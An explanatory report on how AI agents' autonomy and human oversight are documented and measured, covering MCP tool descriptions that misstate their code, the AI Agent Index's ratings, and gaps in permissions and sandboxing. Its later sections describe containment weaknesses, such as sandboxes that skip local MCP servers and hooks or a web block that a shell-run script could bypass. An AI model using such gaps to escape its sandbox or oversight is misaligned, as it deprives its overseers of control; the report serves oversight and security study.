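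An AI model that grades agents' autonomy could be just as sensitive to wording. Asking it whether an agent has adequate human oversight might produce quite different scores from asking whether the agent lacks oversight.

The 97.5% recall was measured on a sample in which half the tools were flagged, but DCIChecker flagged only about one in nine of all the tools it checked. The hand check found 8 wrong results among the 200 flagged tools and 5 among the 200 cleared ones. Applied to the full dataset, these error rates imply about 1,830 correct detections and 380 missed cases, so recall would be about 83%, and about 13% of the tools with descriptions would be inconsistent. Five misses are too few for a precise estimate, but the published rates of inconsistency are probably somewhat low.

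DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of those with descriptions. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool. Santra and colleagues put the share of inconsistent tools in earlier studies at 10% to 13%, and their analyser, ACaM, derives capabilities from code because of these inconsistencies.

### Why the server rate is higher than the tool rate

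The two rates differ because a server counts as inconsistent if even one of its tools is. For example, if ten servers have ten tools each and ten of the hundred tools are inconsistent, the tool rate is 10%. The server rate can be anywhere from 10%, if one server has all the inconsistent tools, to 100%, if each server has one.

The servers in the study had 8.7 tools each on average. If every server had that many, and every tool had the same 9.93% chance of being inconsistent, about 60% of servers would have at least one. The actual figure is 35%, partly because servers vary in size and partly because inconsistent tools cluster. The study's totals imply this distribution:

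| Inconsistent tools on the server | Servers | Inconsistent tools in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,439 | 0 |
| One | 427 | 427 |
| Two | 165 | 330 |
| Three or more | 183 | 1,150 |

The 183 servers in the last row are about 8% of the total but contain 60% of the inconsistent tools. On servers with more than one inconsistent tool, about two-thirds of those tools share the server's most common type of inconsistency. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because developers reuse habits and templates from one tool to the next. An evaluator who finds one false description therefore has good reason to check the rest of the server.

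The tool rate is more useful to someone assessing a single tool, and the server rate to a customer deciding whether to connect a whole server. Neither rate is weighted by use, so they don't show how often deployed agents call inconsistent tools. Both cover descriptions but not annotations, so they can't be used to estimate how many read-only hints are false.

### Which way the errors point

Shi and colleagues sort the inconsistencies into seven types. Four concern the tool's function and make up 75.2% of cases, while the other three are undeclared side effects and account for the remaining 24.8%.

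| Type | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | A tool for submitting trades is supposed to ask for the user's approval, but its code submits them directly |
| Undeclared function | A tool for saving code also changes the file's permissions |
| Wrong function | A weather tool looks up exchange rates |
| Ambiguous function | A tool to "process some data" only inserts two values into a fixed sentence |
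| Heavy use of resources | A tool that returns a document's text also leaves intermediate files on the disk |
| Change of state | A "safe" database tool runs any command and saves the changes |
| Data leak | A PDF converter described as local uploads the file to an outside service |

Some of the examples belong to more than one type. The trading tool, for instance, also changes state without declaring it.

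Overclaiming is the most common type, at 35.4% of cases. It usually makes a tool look more capable than it is, so a rater who relied on the description would overestimate what the agent can do. Undeclared functions and side effects would lead the rater to underestimate it. Adjusting every score in the same direction therefore can't correct the errors.

The trading tool is the most important case for measuring autonomy because its false claim is about oversight. A rater would conclude from the description that a person approves each trade, but the server's code contains no approval step. The developer may have expected the connecting application to ask the user, as many MCP clients do. DCIChecker can't rule this out because it reads only the server's code, and a customer can't tell from the description alone which program is supposed to ask.

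Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute for this kind of comparison. Of the 197 tools that the hand check confirmed as inconsistent, Semgrep flagged 5, Bandit flagged 34, and Agent Scan, an MCP scanner, flagged 50. These scanners look for dangerous code, and code can be harmless by their standards but still not match its description.

### Proposals for richer descriptions

By March 2026, there were five open proposals for new MCP annotations or related features. GitHub and OpenAI staff co-wrote one on trust and sensitivity, based on gaps they found when running MCP in their own products. Another covered governance and user experience, and the other three would add one hint each (`unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`). Several of the proposals were meant to help a client detect when a session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.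 A group with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic was forming to consider the proposals together.

These proposals would mostly improve the record of impact. A client could use the new information to require approval, for example after a tool has brought untrusted content into the session, but the annotation wouldn't show whether the customer had turned that rule on. The governance proposal sounds closest to a record of oversight, but the maintainer Jonathan Hefner responded to an early draft by objecting that it wasn't clear how the proposal would change a client's behavior.

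A company that runs both the server and the client can already record its approval rules in the `_meta` field, which accepts custom entries. Model Context Protocol recommends this for testing an idea before proposing it as a standard. However, off-the-shelf clients would ignore the entry, and a researcher who didn't know to look for it would miss it.

This leaves open who would check the entries. The maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. They argue that anything that is useful only if it's true belongs in the authorization system or the runtime. On this view, the purchasing agent's £500 spending limit should be set on its payment account. An annotation could mention the limit, but the payment provider would enforce it.

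Shi and colleagues propose that registries and marketplaces require evidence that a tool's description matches its code, show users the result and reject clear mismatches. They also want standards bodies to define a structured format for side effects. A registry could use a tool like DCIChecker, but about 4% of its flags were wrong in the hand check, so developers would need a way to appeal. A2A has no standard registry, so someone would have to run one before a similar scheme could cover its cards.

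A registry could catch the trading tool's missing approval step by reading its code. But it couldn't verify that a particular customer has approval turned on without access to that customer's settings, which only the customer or an auditor it admits is likely to have. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose come closer to verifying this, since each would cover a specific configuration.

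Whoever does either kind of check would also have to state which version it covered. A company that hosts its own MCP server can replace the code the day after a registry approves it and leave the description unchanged. Customers would still see the registry's label, and a signature on the description would still be valid.

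## How agent indexes record deployed systems

An agent index is a public database that records the same facts about many agents. Its compilers read each agent's manual, help pages and terms of service, which are available even to buyers who can't see the code. The main example is the AI Agent Index.

### From 67 agents to 30

Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and colleagues compiled the first edition between August 2024 and January 2025. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, it describes 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. A system had to show four characteristics to some degree:

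- underspecification, meaning that it can reach a goal without instructions for each step
- directness of impact, meaning that it acts without a person carrying out its output
- goal-directedness
- long-term planning

The first edition excluded standalone language models and most development frameworks. It gave each named product one entry covering all its releases and configurations, even if they used different models. This kept the database manageable, but an agent's autonomy can change with its configuration, which is why Feng and colleagues propose a separate autonomy certificate for each configuration.

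Most of the 67 agents that Casper and colleagues indexed specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer, and about half were first deployed in the second half of 2024. The researchers found little information about how developers managed risk.

For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues studied fewer agents in more depth, recording 45 fields for each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. The number of agents fell because the selection criteria became stricter, even though developers were releasing agents faster than before. Only nine fields are unchanged from the first edition; 16 are adapted from older fields, 16 are new, and four hold data used to select the agents, such as search volume. Both editions found that developers disclose little about safety, but few other comparisons between the two years are reliable because the criteria and fields changed so much.

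### Which agents qualify

Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidates, checked the list against other databases, and consulted two experts on Chinese products. To be included, an agent had to meet all the agency and practicality criteria and at least one impact criterion.

| Group | Criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Autonomy | At least Level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale |
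| Agency | Goal complexity | Can make at least three tool calls by itself to pursue a high-level goal |
| Agency | Interaction with its environment | Can write to a computer and choose its tools |
| Agency | Generality | Can handle vague instructions and adapt to related tasks |
| Impact | Public interest | At least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars |
| Impact | Market significance | Developer worth at least $1 billion |
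| Impact | Developer significance | Developer belongs to certain industry groups or has signed certain safety commitments |
| Practicality | Public availability | Anyone can get the product |
| Practicality | Deployability | Works with little configuration and no software engineering |
| Practicality | General purpose | Not limited to one domain |

The email assistant from earlier sections would probably fail the last test because it only handles mail. GitHub Copilot fails because it only does coding, but Claude Code passes because it can use code for other kinds of work. The public availability test excludes agents that companies use only internally. Staufer and colleagues describe these agents as much more opaque than public products.

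The AI Agent Index can't show how common autonomous agents are because of its autonomy criterion. To estimate that, researchers would need a sample of AI products that included assistants with no autonomy. The index's *Further Details* page for the 2025 edition claims that autonomy levels are rising as releases accelerate, but its figures don't show a trend because they compare different types of product at one point in time.

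The Level 2 minimum applies to an agent's most autonomous mode, so several agents in the index have ranges that start at Level 1. As worded, the criterion requires a system to perform most tasks independently and rely on a person for critical decisions. On Feng and colleagues' scale, that sounds more like Level 3 or 4 than Level 2, where the user and agent share the work.

### How the annotators filled in the fields

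Seven of the paper's authors filled in the entries, using only public sources such as documentation, websites, demos and published papers. Where they could, they created accounts to look at the products' interfaces, but they didn't run experiments. Each annotator filled in particular categories of fields for all 30 agents, which helped them apply the same standard to every product.

For open-source agents, the annotators read the documentation and readme files but did not analyse the code. Seven of the 30 agents have an open-source framework or harness, so a rater could check those entries against the code. If a developer changed an agent to no longer ask for approval by default but forgot to update the documentation, the index would repeat the error, while a rater who read the code could catch it.

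Many enterprise products are platforms on which customers build their own agents. The annotators rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure, and the guide required them to note the defaults. They therefore didn't have to guess what a typical customer builds, but the rating is the upper limit of the platform's designed autonomy. A cautious customer's agent may be much less autonomous than the rating suggests, as with AutoGen Studio in the code-inspection pilot.

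The annotators used "None" when they could confirm that something was absent and "None found" when they could find no public information. For example, the stop-control field should be "None" if a manual says that users can't stop a task once it has started, and "None found" if the manual doesn't mention stopping. ACaM, the program analyser, makes the same distinction between "no" and "unknown".

### Why the cross-checks don't measure agreement

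At least one other annotator reviewed every field, and the team resolved discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%) through discussion. This rate is not directly comparable to that of the AutoGen pilot, where the three raters disagreed on 16 of 50 scores, because the pilot's raters each scored the applications themselves. A reviewer who starts from someone else's answer may accept a reasonable one without considering what they would have written.

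The 2.7% discrepancy rate covers many fields that are easy to fill in, such as the product's name, website and developer. Staufer and colleagues don't report how many of the 37 discrepancies concerned autonomy levels. If annotators had disagreed about the level of 15 of the 30 agents, those disagreements would be only 1.1% of all fields.

GPT-5.2 then screened the annotations using web search. It was given each existing annotation and told to look for primary sources, propose a verified version and rate its confidence. A human annotator compared the two versions and checked the sources. This process could catch an outdated price or a missed help page, but the model's check was not independent because its prompt included the existing annotation. It also searched mainly for developers' own pages, so it could repeat any errors in them.

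Finally, the team sent the draft entries to the companies on 12 December 2025 and gave them until 11 January to reply. About 23% responded, but the team received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. Companies that didn't reply may have agreed with their entries or may never have read them, and those that did have an interest in how their products look.

These checks make factual errors less likely, but they don't show whether two people would assign the same autonomy level from the same documents. Kevin Feng co-wrote both the scale and the index, which may have helped the team apply the scale correctly but doesn't show that other people could. Other researchers could test for agreement by having two people rate each agent from the team's archived web sources without seeing the published level.

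### Autonomy levels by product type

The AI Agent Index front page gives a typical range of autonomy levels for each type of product. Several individual ratings fall outside these ranges.

| Type | Agents | Typical levels | Individual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1–3 | Claude Code 1–4; ChatGPT Agent 2–4; Perplexity's deep research mode 5 |
| Browser | 5 | 4–5 | Perplexity Comet 4–5; ChatGPT Atlas 2–4 |
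| Enterprise, while a customer builds the agent | 13 | 1–2 | Salesforce Agentforce 1; HubSpot Breeze 1–3 |
| Enterprise, once the agent is running | 13 | 3–5 | Salesforce Agentforce 3; HubSpot Breeze 5 with automatic triggers |

Staufer and colleagues apply Levels 1 to 3 to "chat-first assistants" and name Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt. The range seems to generalise from these three of the twelve chat products, since the category also includes agents that can work through many steps alone.

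Comet and Browser Use give the user no way to take part once a task has started. The paper counts both among the five browser agents, but the front page lists Browser Use as an enterprise product. Reclassifying one agent in such a small group noticeably changes any percentage for the group.

Enterprise agents can often start work without being asked. Staufer and colleagues name six that can respond to an event, such as a new email or a database change, and finish the task without human involvement.

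### Approvals, traces, stop controls and containment

The autonomy level summarises the user's role, while other fields record specific controls. These are the main results across the 30 agents:

| Control | What the public information shows |
|---|---|
| Approval | 3 command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands; 4 browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying |
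| Live oversight | 5 offer a "watch mode" for critical actions |
| Execution traces | 10 show detailed actions and visible reasoning; 6 show a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool traces |
| Stop controls | 20 document a way to pause or stop; 4 document none despite running autonomously |
| Guardrails | 8 limit what tools can do; 7 have defences against malicious instructions hidden in content; 9 document no guardrails |
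| Sandboxing | 9 document a sandbox or virtual machine |

The approval results cover only seven of the 30 agents, so they don't show whether the others ask for approval. A buyer interested in one of those would have to read its entry.

The four agents without a documented stop control are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. If the email assistant worked this way, the shop couldn't stop a faulty batch of replies without also stopping its other agents.

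For many enterprise agents, the annotators also couldn't tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. This matters most for agents that start automatically, since nobody may be watching when they begin. A log would help staff find out afterwards which customers received a mistaken email, though it wouldn't prevent the email from being sent.

Sandboxing is documented mainly for browser agents and developer tools. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents have documented guardrails that customers can set up, but no documented containment. A chart by Staufer and colleagues shows "None found" for sandboxing on 17 of the 30 agents, and another nine have documented sandboxing. The paper doesn't explain the remaining four, which may be marked "None" or "Not applicable", or may have documented measures too limited to count as a sandbox.

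### What the missing information means

The index has eight safety fields, covering guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues report no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields (56%), compared with 227 of the 1,350 entries across all fields (17%).

These counts may not use the same marker. In the chart behind the 227, Staufer and colleagues grouped "None" with "None found". Another chart counts only "None found" in the safety fields, and its bars total 133 instead of 135. One version of the paper's annotation guide uses "Not available" where another uses "None found". A researcher would need to recount the published dataset to settle this.

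The discrepancy is too small to change the comparison. The 227 missing entries include those in the safety fields, so if at least 133 are safety entries, at most 94 of the other 1,110 entries are missing, or about 8%. Safety information is therefore more than six times as likely to be missing as other information.

However, this partly reflects which fields the index contains. Every product has a name and a website, so those fields are never empty. The field for known incidents may be empty simply because a product has had none. That field accounts for 22 of the 133 missing safety entries in the chart. Without it, 111 of 210 safety entries (53%) are still missing.

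A field can also contain text without disclosing much. The chart shows "None found" for the internal evaluations of 21 agents, but the paper reports that 25 disclose no internal safety results. Some of the remaining entries must therefore describe something other than results.

Information is missing from 66% of safety fields for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. The AI Agent Index identifies 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" and reports that only four have any disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself.

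Missing information is useful evidence about what a company discloses. If trained annotators, a web-searching model and an email to the company didn't turn up a description of an agent's sandbox, an ordinary buyer probably won't find one either. But the agent may still have a sandbox, which the company might describe only to paying customers. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied on documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed safety practices described in other languages.

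If an autonomy score counted "None found" as no safeguard, it would penalise companies for poor documentation, but if it left the field out, companies could improve their scores by publishing less. Before signing a contract, a buyer can avoid both problems by asking the company for the missing information. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that policymakers may need to set structured requirements.

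### Claude Code, rated Level 1 to Level 4

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which users run from a terminal. Its entry in the AI Agent Index rates its autonomy from Level 1 to Level 4 and explains the range by describing two modes. Other fields in the entry describe settings that also affect its autonomy but aren't assigned levels.

| Setting | What Claude Code does | Level in the entry |
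|---|---|---|
| Plan mode | Behaves most like a simple chatbot | Apparently 1 |
| Usual permissions | Asks before running commands, editing files or reading files outside its starting folder | Not given |
| Auto-approve mode | Takes several steps with different tools without approval, and asks for clarification as needed | Apparently 4 |
| Sandbox enabled | Runs commands with limited file and network access and asks for permission less often | Not given |

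The usual permissions are hard to place on the scale. The user approves actions, which suggests Level 4, but Claude Code may ask about routine edits as well as consequential ones. A user who reads and corrects each edit may be closer to a collaborator, at Level 2. The entry gives no level for this setting, though new users may encounter it first.

Claude Code's approval field begins with "Yes" and then lists the actions that need permission. A buyer who read only this field could conclude that a person always approves Claude Code's commands, but the autonomy field shows that auto-approve mode removes this step.

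Claude Code's sandbox setting shows why impact and oversight also need to be read together. Turning the sandbox on limits what a command can reach, and Claude Code then asks for permission less often, so the agent becomes more independent within a smaller area. A single autonomy level can't express this change. A company might reasonably prefer this arrangement to frequent prompts without a sandbox.

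Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety fields for only one agent, Claude Code. But four of those fields refer to one document, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Claude Code can use. Under the annotation guide, evaluations of a model alone don't count as evaluations of an agent unless the annotator puts them in context. Including the card is defensible because it has a section on agentic misuse and a test of tool use. Still, a complete set of fields doesn't mean that someone tested Claude Code under each of the settings in the table.

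### HubSpot Breeze, before and after deployment

HubSpot's Breeze agents handle business tasks such as qualifying sales leads. A customer builds one by filling in fields in a prompt template, without writing code. Staufer and colleagues rate Breeze at Levels 1 to 3 during this design phase and Level 5 once an agent is running with automatic triggers.

"Design" here means the customer's work of building an agent. The lower rating describes how much help HubSpot's software gives the person filling in the template, so it doesn't measure designed autonomy in this report's sense. The Level 5 rating describes what the finished agent can do. Combining the two ratings into one range of 1 to 5 would wrongly suggest that a running agent can be set to any level in between.

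The second rating is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to let Breeze update customer records. Whether a particular agent is at Level 5 depends on how the customer has set its approvals and triggers. The paper is inconsistent about Breeze. It leaves Breeze off its list of six enterprise platforms that run without human involvement, although its case study describes the same kind of automatic trigger.

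HubSpot writes on its product page that Breeze agents "run on their own" but that customers "always stay in control" through guardrails, approvals and visibility. The claim about control is hard to reconcile with the fact that approval is optional for background work and that the annotators found no documented stop control. The claim may be fair for customers who leave approvals on, and HubSpot may have a stop control that the annotators missed.

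Staufer and colleagues suggest that Breeze's focus on internal databases and company tools creates a "natural sandbox" that limits its effect on the outside world. Unlike a sandbox enforced from outside the agent, this limit depends on which tools the customer connects. It also seems weak for some uses. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* describes a customer agent that resolves support tickets automatically, so a wrong answer could reach people outside the company.

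The same page lists security frameworks from NIST and OWASP. Staufer and colleagues found this emphasis on compliance typical of enterprise platforms. They also recorded certifications and a penetration test for Breeze, but no published method or results for the test. This information may help a buyer judge HubSpot's general security practices, but it doesn't show which actions a Breeze agent can take without approval.

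Documenting a running HubSpot agent's autonomy would require both HubSpot's description of the available controls and the customer's record of which ones are on. HubSpot can't anticipate every customer's configuration, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model, which comes from OpenAI.

### What a range tells a buyer or regulator

The upper end of a range shows how little human involvement the product allows, which matters to a buyer worried that an employee might choose the least restrictive setting. The lower end shows how much involvement the buyer can insist on. Claude Code's range starts at Level 1, so a cautious company can use it much like a chatbot. Comet's starts at Level 4, so according to the index, a buyer can't configure it to plan each task with the user.

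The range is less useful for comparing products. Claude Code is rated 1 to 4 and ChatGPT Agent 2 to 4, but Claude Code could be the more autonomous of the two in use if one company runs it in auto-approve mode and another has ChatGPT Agent ask about every purchase. Two products with the same range could also default to opposite ends of it.

Suppose the law firm wants to let its staff use Claude Code to organise case files. The range tells the firm that some settings would let the agent work without approval. Before deciding, the firm would also need to know:

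- which setting is on when a new user starts
- which actions each setting allows without approval
- whether an administrator can lock the setting for everyone
- whether the setting covers tools from connected MCP servers
- whether the firm can find out later which setting someone used

The entry covers part of the second question and little of the rest. Annotators could replace the range with a short list of conditions, such as "Level 4 if the user turns on auto-approve", but that would take more work per product, and they would have to repeat it whenever the settings changed.

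If a regulator set a rule for all agents at Level 4 or above and applied it to the upper end of each agent's autonomy range, the rule would cover Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze, even for customers who keep every approval step. If the regulator applied it to the default setting, the rule would miss customers who turn those steps off. Regulators could instead require developers to document the upper limit and the default, and require the organisations that deploy agents to record the settings they choose. The index's fields could be a starting point for the developers' documentation, but a public index can't supply the deployers' records.

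### Corrections and other indexes

In June 2026, the AI Agent Index front page still showed the 2025 edition. Staufer and colleagues accept corrections through an online form and have promised to keep fixing errors, but each entry mainly describes a product as it was at the end of 2025. Product settings can change faster than the index does. According to Rework's commercial guide *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents* (2026), HubSpot's March 2026 release included a feature called CRM Tool Approval Controls. If so, a buyer now needs to check HubSpot's current documentation as well as the index.

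Other databases cover parts of the same subject. Staufer and colleagues mention Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents' results on nine benchmarks, and AIAgentsList.com, which lists more than 600 products that the site's makers call agentic. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the companies that develop the underlying models, and the AI Incident Database collects reports of harm. Staufer and colleagues knew of no framework comparable to their own for documenting agents.

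Amplifying publishes a narrower record of oversight, which tracks whether a person reviewed an agent's code changes before they became part of a software project. In a sample of 268 accepted changes to significant projects, mostly from July and August 2026, people had reviewed 45.5%. This measures exercised autonomy in coding, while the AI Agent Index documents the controls a product offers. A coding agent could have a well-documented approval step in the index and still have most of its accepted changes go unreviewed.

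## What code and documents miss about permissions and sandboxing

A read-only token or a blocked network connection can stop an agent's action even when no human has to approve it. Measuring an agent's autonomy therefore requires information about its permissions and sandbox, but its code and documentation often contain little about either.

### Four separate questions

If a vendor says its agent "runs in a sandbox with limited access", the buyer still needs to look in different places to find out which tools the agent has, what its credentials authorize it to do, what boundary surrounds it, and whether that boundary works.

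| Question | Where to find the answer | Visible in the code? | Visible in public documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools exist? | Source code and the customer's list of connected servers | Built-in tools, yes; connected tools, often not | Usually, in general terms |
| What authority do the credentials carry? | The service that issued them, such as a mail or cloud provider | At most, the access that the code requests | Sometimes the access requested, but not what a customer granted |
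| What boundary surrounds the agent? | Container settings, firewall rules and cloud settings | Only the part that the code sets up | Sometimes, as a product feature |
| Does the boundary work? | Tests and logs of the running system | No | Only if someone publishes a test |

A typical program reads its token from a file or an environment variable that the customer fills in, so the code shows where the token comes from but not what it allows. Even finding the token may not help, since many tokens are random strings and only the issuing service has a record of what they permit. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports text resembling a credential in the configuration files of 3.2% of 10,008 public GitHub repositories. A search like this can suggest that a secret has leaked, but it doesn't show what the secret gives access to.

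An agent's authority is also hard to summarise. Suppose one permission covers mail and contacts, and another covers mail and files. Either is enough to summarise an inbox, and neither includes the other, so the task has no single smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one minimal option for 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. Rating scales tend to obscure the choice between such permissions. Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request data or an operation) and one that reaches 11. A useful record of an agent's authority would list the operations it can perform, because labels such as "medium" or "least privilege" omit too much.

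Source code can show whether a product has a built-in sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for coding. OpenAI's Codex CLI includes operating-system sandboxing for three platforms, while Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, only limits its cost and number of steps. Searching for the word "sandbox" isn't enough, because OpenCode, another of the eleven, uses the word for separate working copies of a project, which keep edits apart but don't stop a program from reaching the rest of the machine.

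A real sandbox may cover only part of an agent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox doesn't apply to local MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). Both run with the user's full access. If the law firm turned on the sandbox and connected a mail program through a local MCP server, the sandbox wouldn't limit that program.

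### The same code in two deployments

Suppose the law firm and the shop both install the AutoGen version of the email assistant, with `human_input_mode` set to `"NEVER"`. One agent writes scripts, and the other runs them in a Docker container without human approval. The scripts read a mail token from a file in their working folder. Each customer supplies its own file, so the token isn't in the code.

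The law firm has its own mail server and supplies a read-only token. Its firewall lets the container connect to the mail server but blocks all outbound connections to the internet. The shop supplies an administrator token and leaves the network open. A rater who applies the code flags gets these scores:

| Attribute | Law firm | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Higher | Higher |
| Environment | Lower | Lower |
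| Orchestration | Middle | Middle |
| Human-in-the-loop | Higher | Higher |
| Observability | Higher | Higher |

Program analysis of the same code wouldn't separate them either. ACaM would find that both assistants can run generated code. IAL-Scan would find the same limit of five replies, and Agentproof would find that both can reach the code-running step without a human decision. Yet the two assistants can do very different things:

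| A script tries to | Law firm | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Send a reply | Mail server refuses | Succeeds |
| Delete a colleague's mailbox | Mail server refuses | Succeeds |
| Upload messages to an outside website | Firewall blocks it | Succeeds |

Better flags or deeper code analysis can't fix this, because the difference isn't in the code. The scores may be accurate for designed autonomy, since the developer wrote an assistant that can do all four things unsupervised, but they mislead anyone who uses them to judge granted autonomy.

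Feng and colleagues' levels wouldn't distinguish the two deployments either. Nobody at the law firm or the shop takes part while the scripts run, so both customers are observers, which is Level 5. In Cihon and colleagues' terms, the two deployments have the same oversight and differ only in impact.

The token and the firewall also limit different things. With a read-only token and an open network, the assistant couldn't delete any mail, but it could upload every message it read. With an administrator token and no outbound network, it could empty every mailbox but couldn't send the contents to an outside website. An assessor who checks only one could miss a problem with the other.

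### What the environment flag leaves out

Both assistants get the lowest environment score, "constrained", even though the shop's assistant has open internet access. Cihon and colleagues define this level as having limits on internet access, memory and computing power. But the flag assigns it when Docker is on and `browser_config` isn't set, which doesn't establish any of those limits.

Cihon and colleagues note that a container can reach the internet by default, and the flag doesn't show whether a developer has limited the container's network access, memory or computing power. Leaving out `browser_config` means only that the agent has no browsing tool set up that way. An agent that can write and run its own programs can request a web page with a short Python script instead.

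A container with Docker's default settings fits the paper's definition of the middle level, "protected", which requires only that the agent can't directly modify the machine it runs on. The flag therefore makes some applications look more constrained than they are. This error matters less for an agent that can only use preset tools, since without a browser it may lose its main route to the web. A better rule would consider the actions score before treating a missing browser as evidence.

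The mismatch could affect at most one environment score in the pilot, because only GraphRag_Ollama received the lowest level. It would matter more if an AI grader applied the flag to thousands of repositories, because the grader would rate every application with Docker on and no browser as constrained.

Raters could instead check how the container starts. Docker has options that disconnect a container from the network and cap its memory and processor use, and these options often appear in a startup script or configuration file. If raters find network, memory and processor limits there, the lowest level is justified. But raters following this rule would still miss the law firm's firewall, which is outside the container's settings, and would rate the firm's assistant as less constrained than it is.

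### Infrastructure settings are also text

An advocate of static measures could reply that the inspector has read too few files. Firewall rules, container settings and access policies are also text, and many companies keep them in files alongside their code. With both customers' settings, an inspector could tell the two deployments apart without running either. The mail server's role definitions would show what each token allows, and the firewall rules would show where each container can connect.

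Research on other software shows that this reply is largely right about credentials and boundaries. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. According to its analyser, PrivLess, developers' access policies granted 538,390 permissions, but the applications appeared to need only 1,896.

PrivLess estimated that 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed, so the problem is less widespread than those totals suggest. The excess was larger in applications that used wildcards, which can grant every operation in a service at once. These applications could lose 98.7% of their permissions, compared with 61.8% for the rest.

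It is harder to work out which permissions an agent needs. PrivLess relies on an application's code largely determining which operations it performs, but the email assistant writes new scripts every morning. An inspector can still read which permissions each customer has granted, which is the main information needed to assess granted autonomy. Deciding whether those permissions are excessive requires judging what the customer wants the assistant to do.

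### What public repositories contain

The reply also works only if the settings are in files the inspector can get. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined coding agents in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a repository. It found 9,265 current workflows with evidence of an agent, mostly for reviewing code changes or sorting issues. Of the workflows that start when someone posts an issue or comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% declare what the workflow's access token may do.

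A workflow that doesn't declare its token's permissions gets defaults from the repository's or organisation's settings, which aren't in the workflow file. For the 81% that lack this declaration, a reader would have to ask the owner what the token allows. Outsiders may be able to supply text that the agent reads in these workflows, so the missing information matters.

Ogenrwot and colleagues also examined 1,120 source files for GitHub Agentic Workflows, which turns written instructions into automated jobs. Of these files, 50.8% declare a custom network policy and 2.7% explicitly declare sandboxing. The share that run in a sandbox may be higher, because a job may get one by default without its author mentioning it. The dataset covers only declarations, so it can't show which boundaries were in place when a job ran.

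Madatha found an even lower rate, with only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%) declaring explicit permissions, compared with 33% of the GitHub Actions workflows in the same study. Madatha calls this result only indicative, because the parser was fragile and a few errors could change it. The sample also included `CLAUDE.md` files, which contain instructions for the model and aren't where developers would normally put permission rules. The 0.5% therefore probably understates how often developers declare permissions in the files meant for them.

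Some settings never reach the repository. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) studied 2,853 repositories with configuration for coding agents. At most 20% of the 1,297 repositories that used Claude Code contained a Claude Code settings file. Developers configure GitHub Copilot's settings and MCP servers through GitHub's website, so even a complete copy of one of the 957 repositories where Copilot appeared wouldn't include them.

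Claude Code's sandbox setting can be in a local project file, the user's own settings or an organisation's centrally managed settings. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* explains that Claude Code combines the deny entries from all of these places, and that no place can remove another's entries. A deny entry in a repository is therefore fairly strong evidence of a restriction, but an allow rule is weaker evidence of permission, because an administrator may have denied the same action elsewhere.

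*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using agents' settings to compare repositories where agents have high autonomy with those where they are supervised more closely. That comparison would need to treat missing settings as unknown, since a developer may keep strict rules in a personal file.

Even a complete settings file can be hard to interpret. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a Claude Code configuration that is supposed to block all web access. It denies the built-in web tools and a few download commands, but it allows all other shell commands, which could include a Python script that connects to the internet. The file also turns on the sandbox, so whether the configuration blocks all web access depends on the sandbox's network rules. The file doesn't list any, so the reader has to know the defaults for that version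 of Claude Code.

### Checking whether a tool uses its sandbox

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, developed a static check of a tool's effects and of whether its code uses a sandbox correctly. Their example is a tool whose description says that it writes text to a file. Its code also sends usage data, including the length of the text, to an outside service. Their analysis follows the tool's inputs to the operations they affect and produces a short summary called a synopsis:

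| Input | Effect |
|---|---|
| File path | Writes to the file system |
| Text | Writes to the file system |
| Text | Sends data over the network |

The last row shows the effect missing from the description. A client can then compare the synopsis with the user's policy, which might allow file changes but forbid network use when the code is confidential.

The synopsis can't show which file the tool will change, because the model supplies the path at run time. If the policy allows changes only in one project folder, static analysis alone would have to reject the tool, even if every change would be in that folder. Adam and colleagues therefore ask tool developers to put a small sandbox around each operation. The client sends the policy's limits with each call, and the sandbox checks the path against them. Static analysis then confirms that no operation bypasses a sandbox and that the tool's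 code can't alter the limits.

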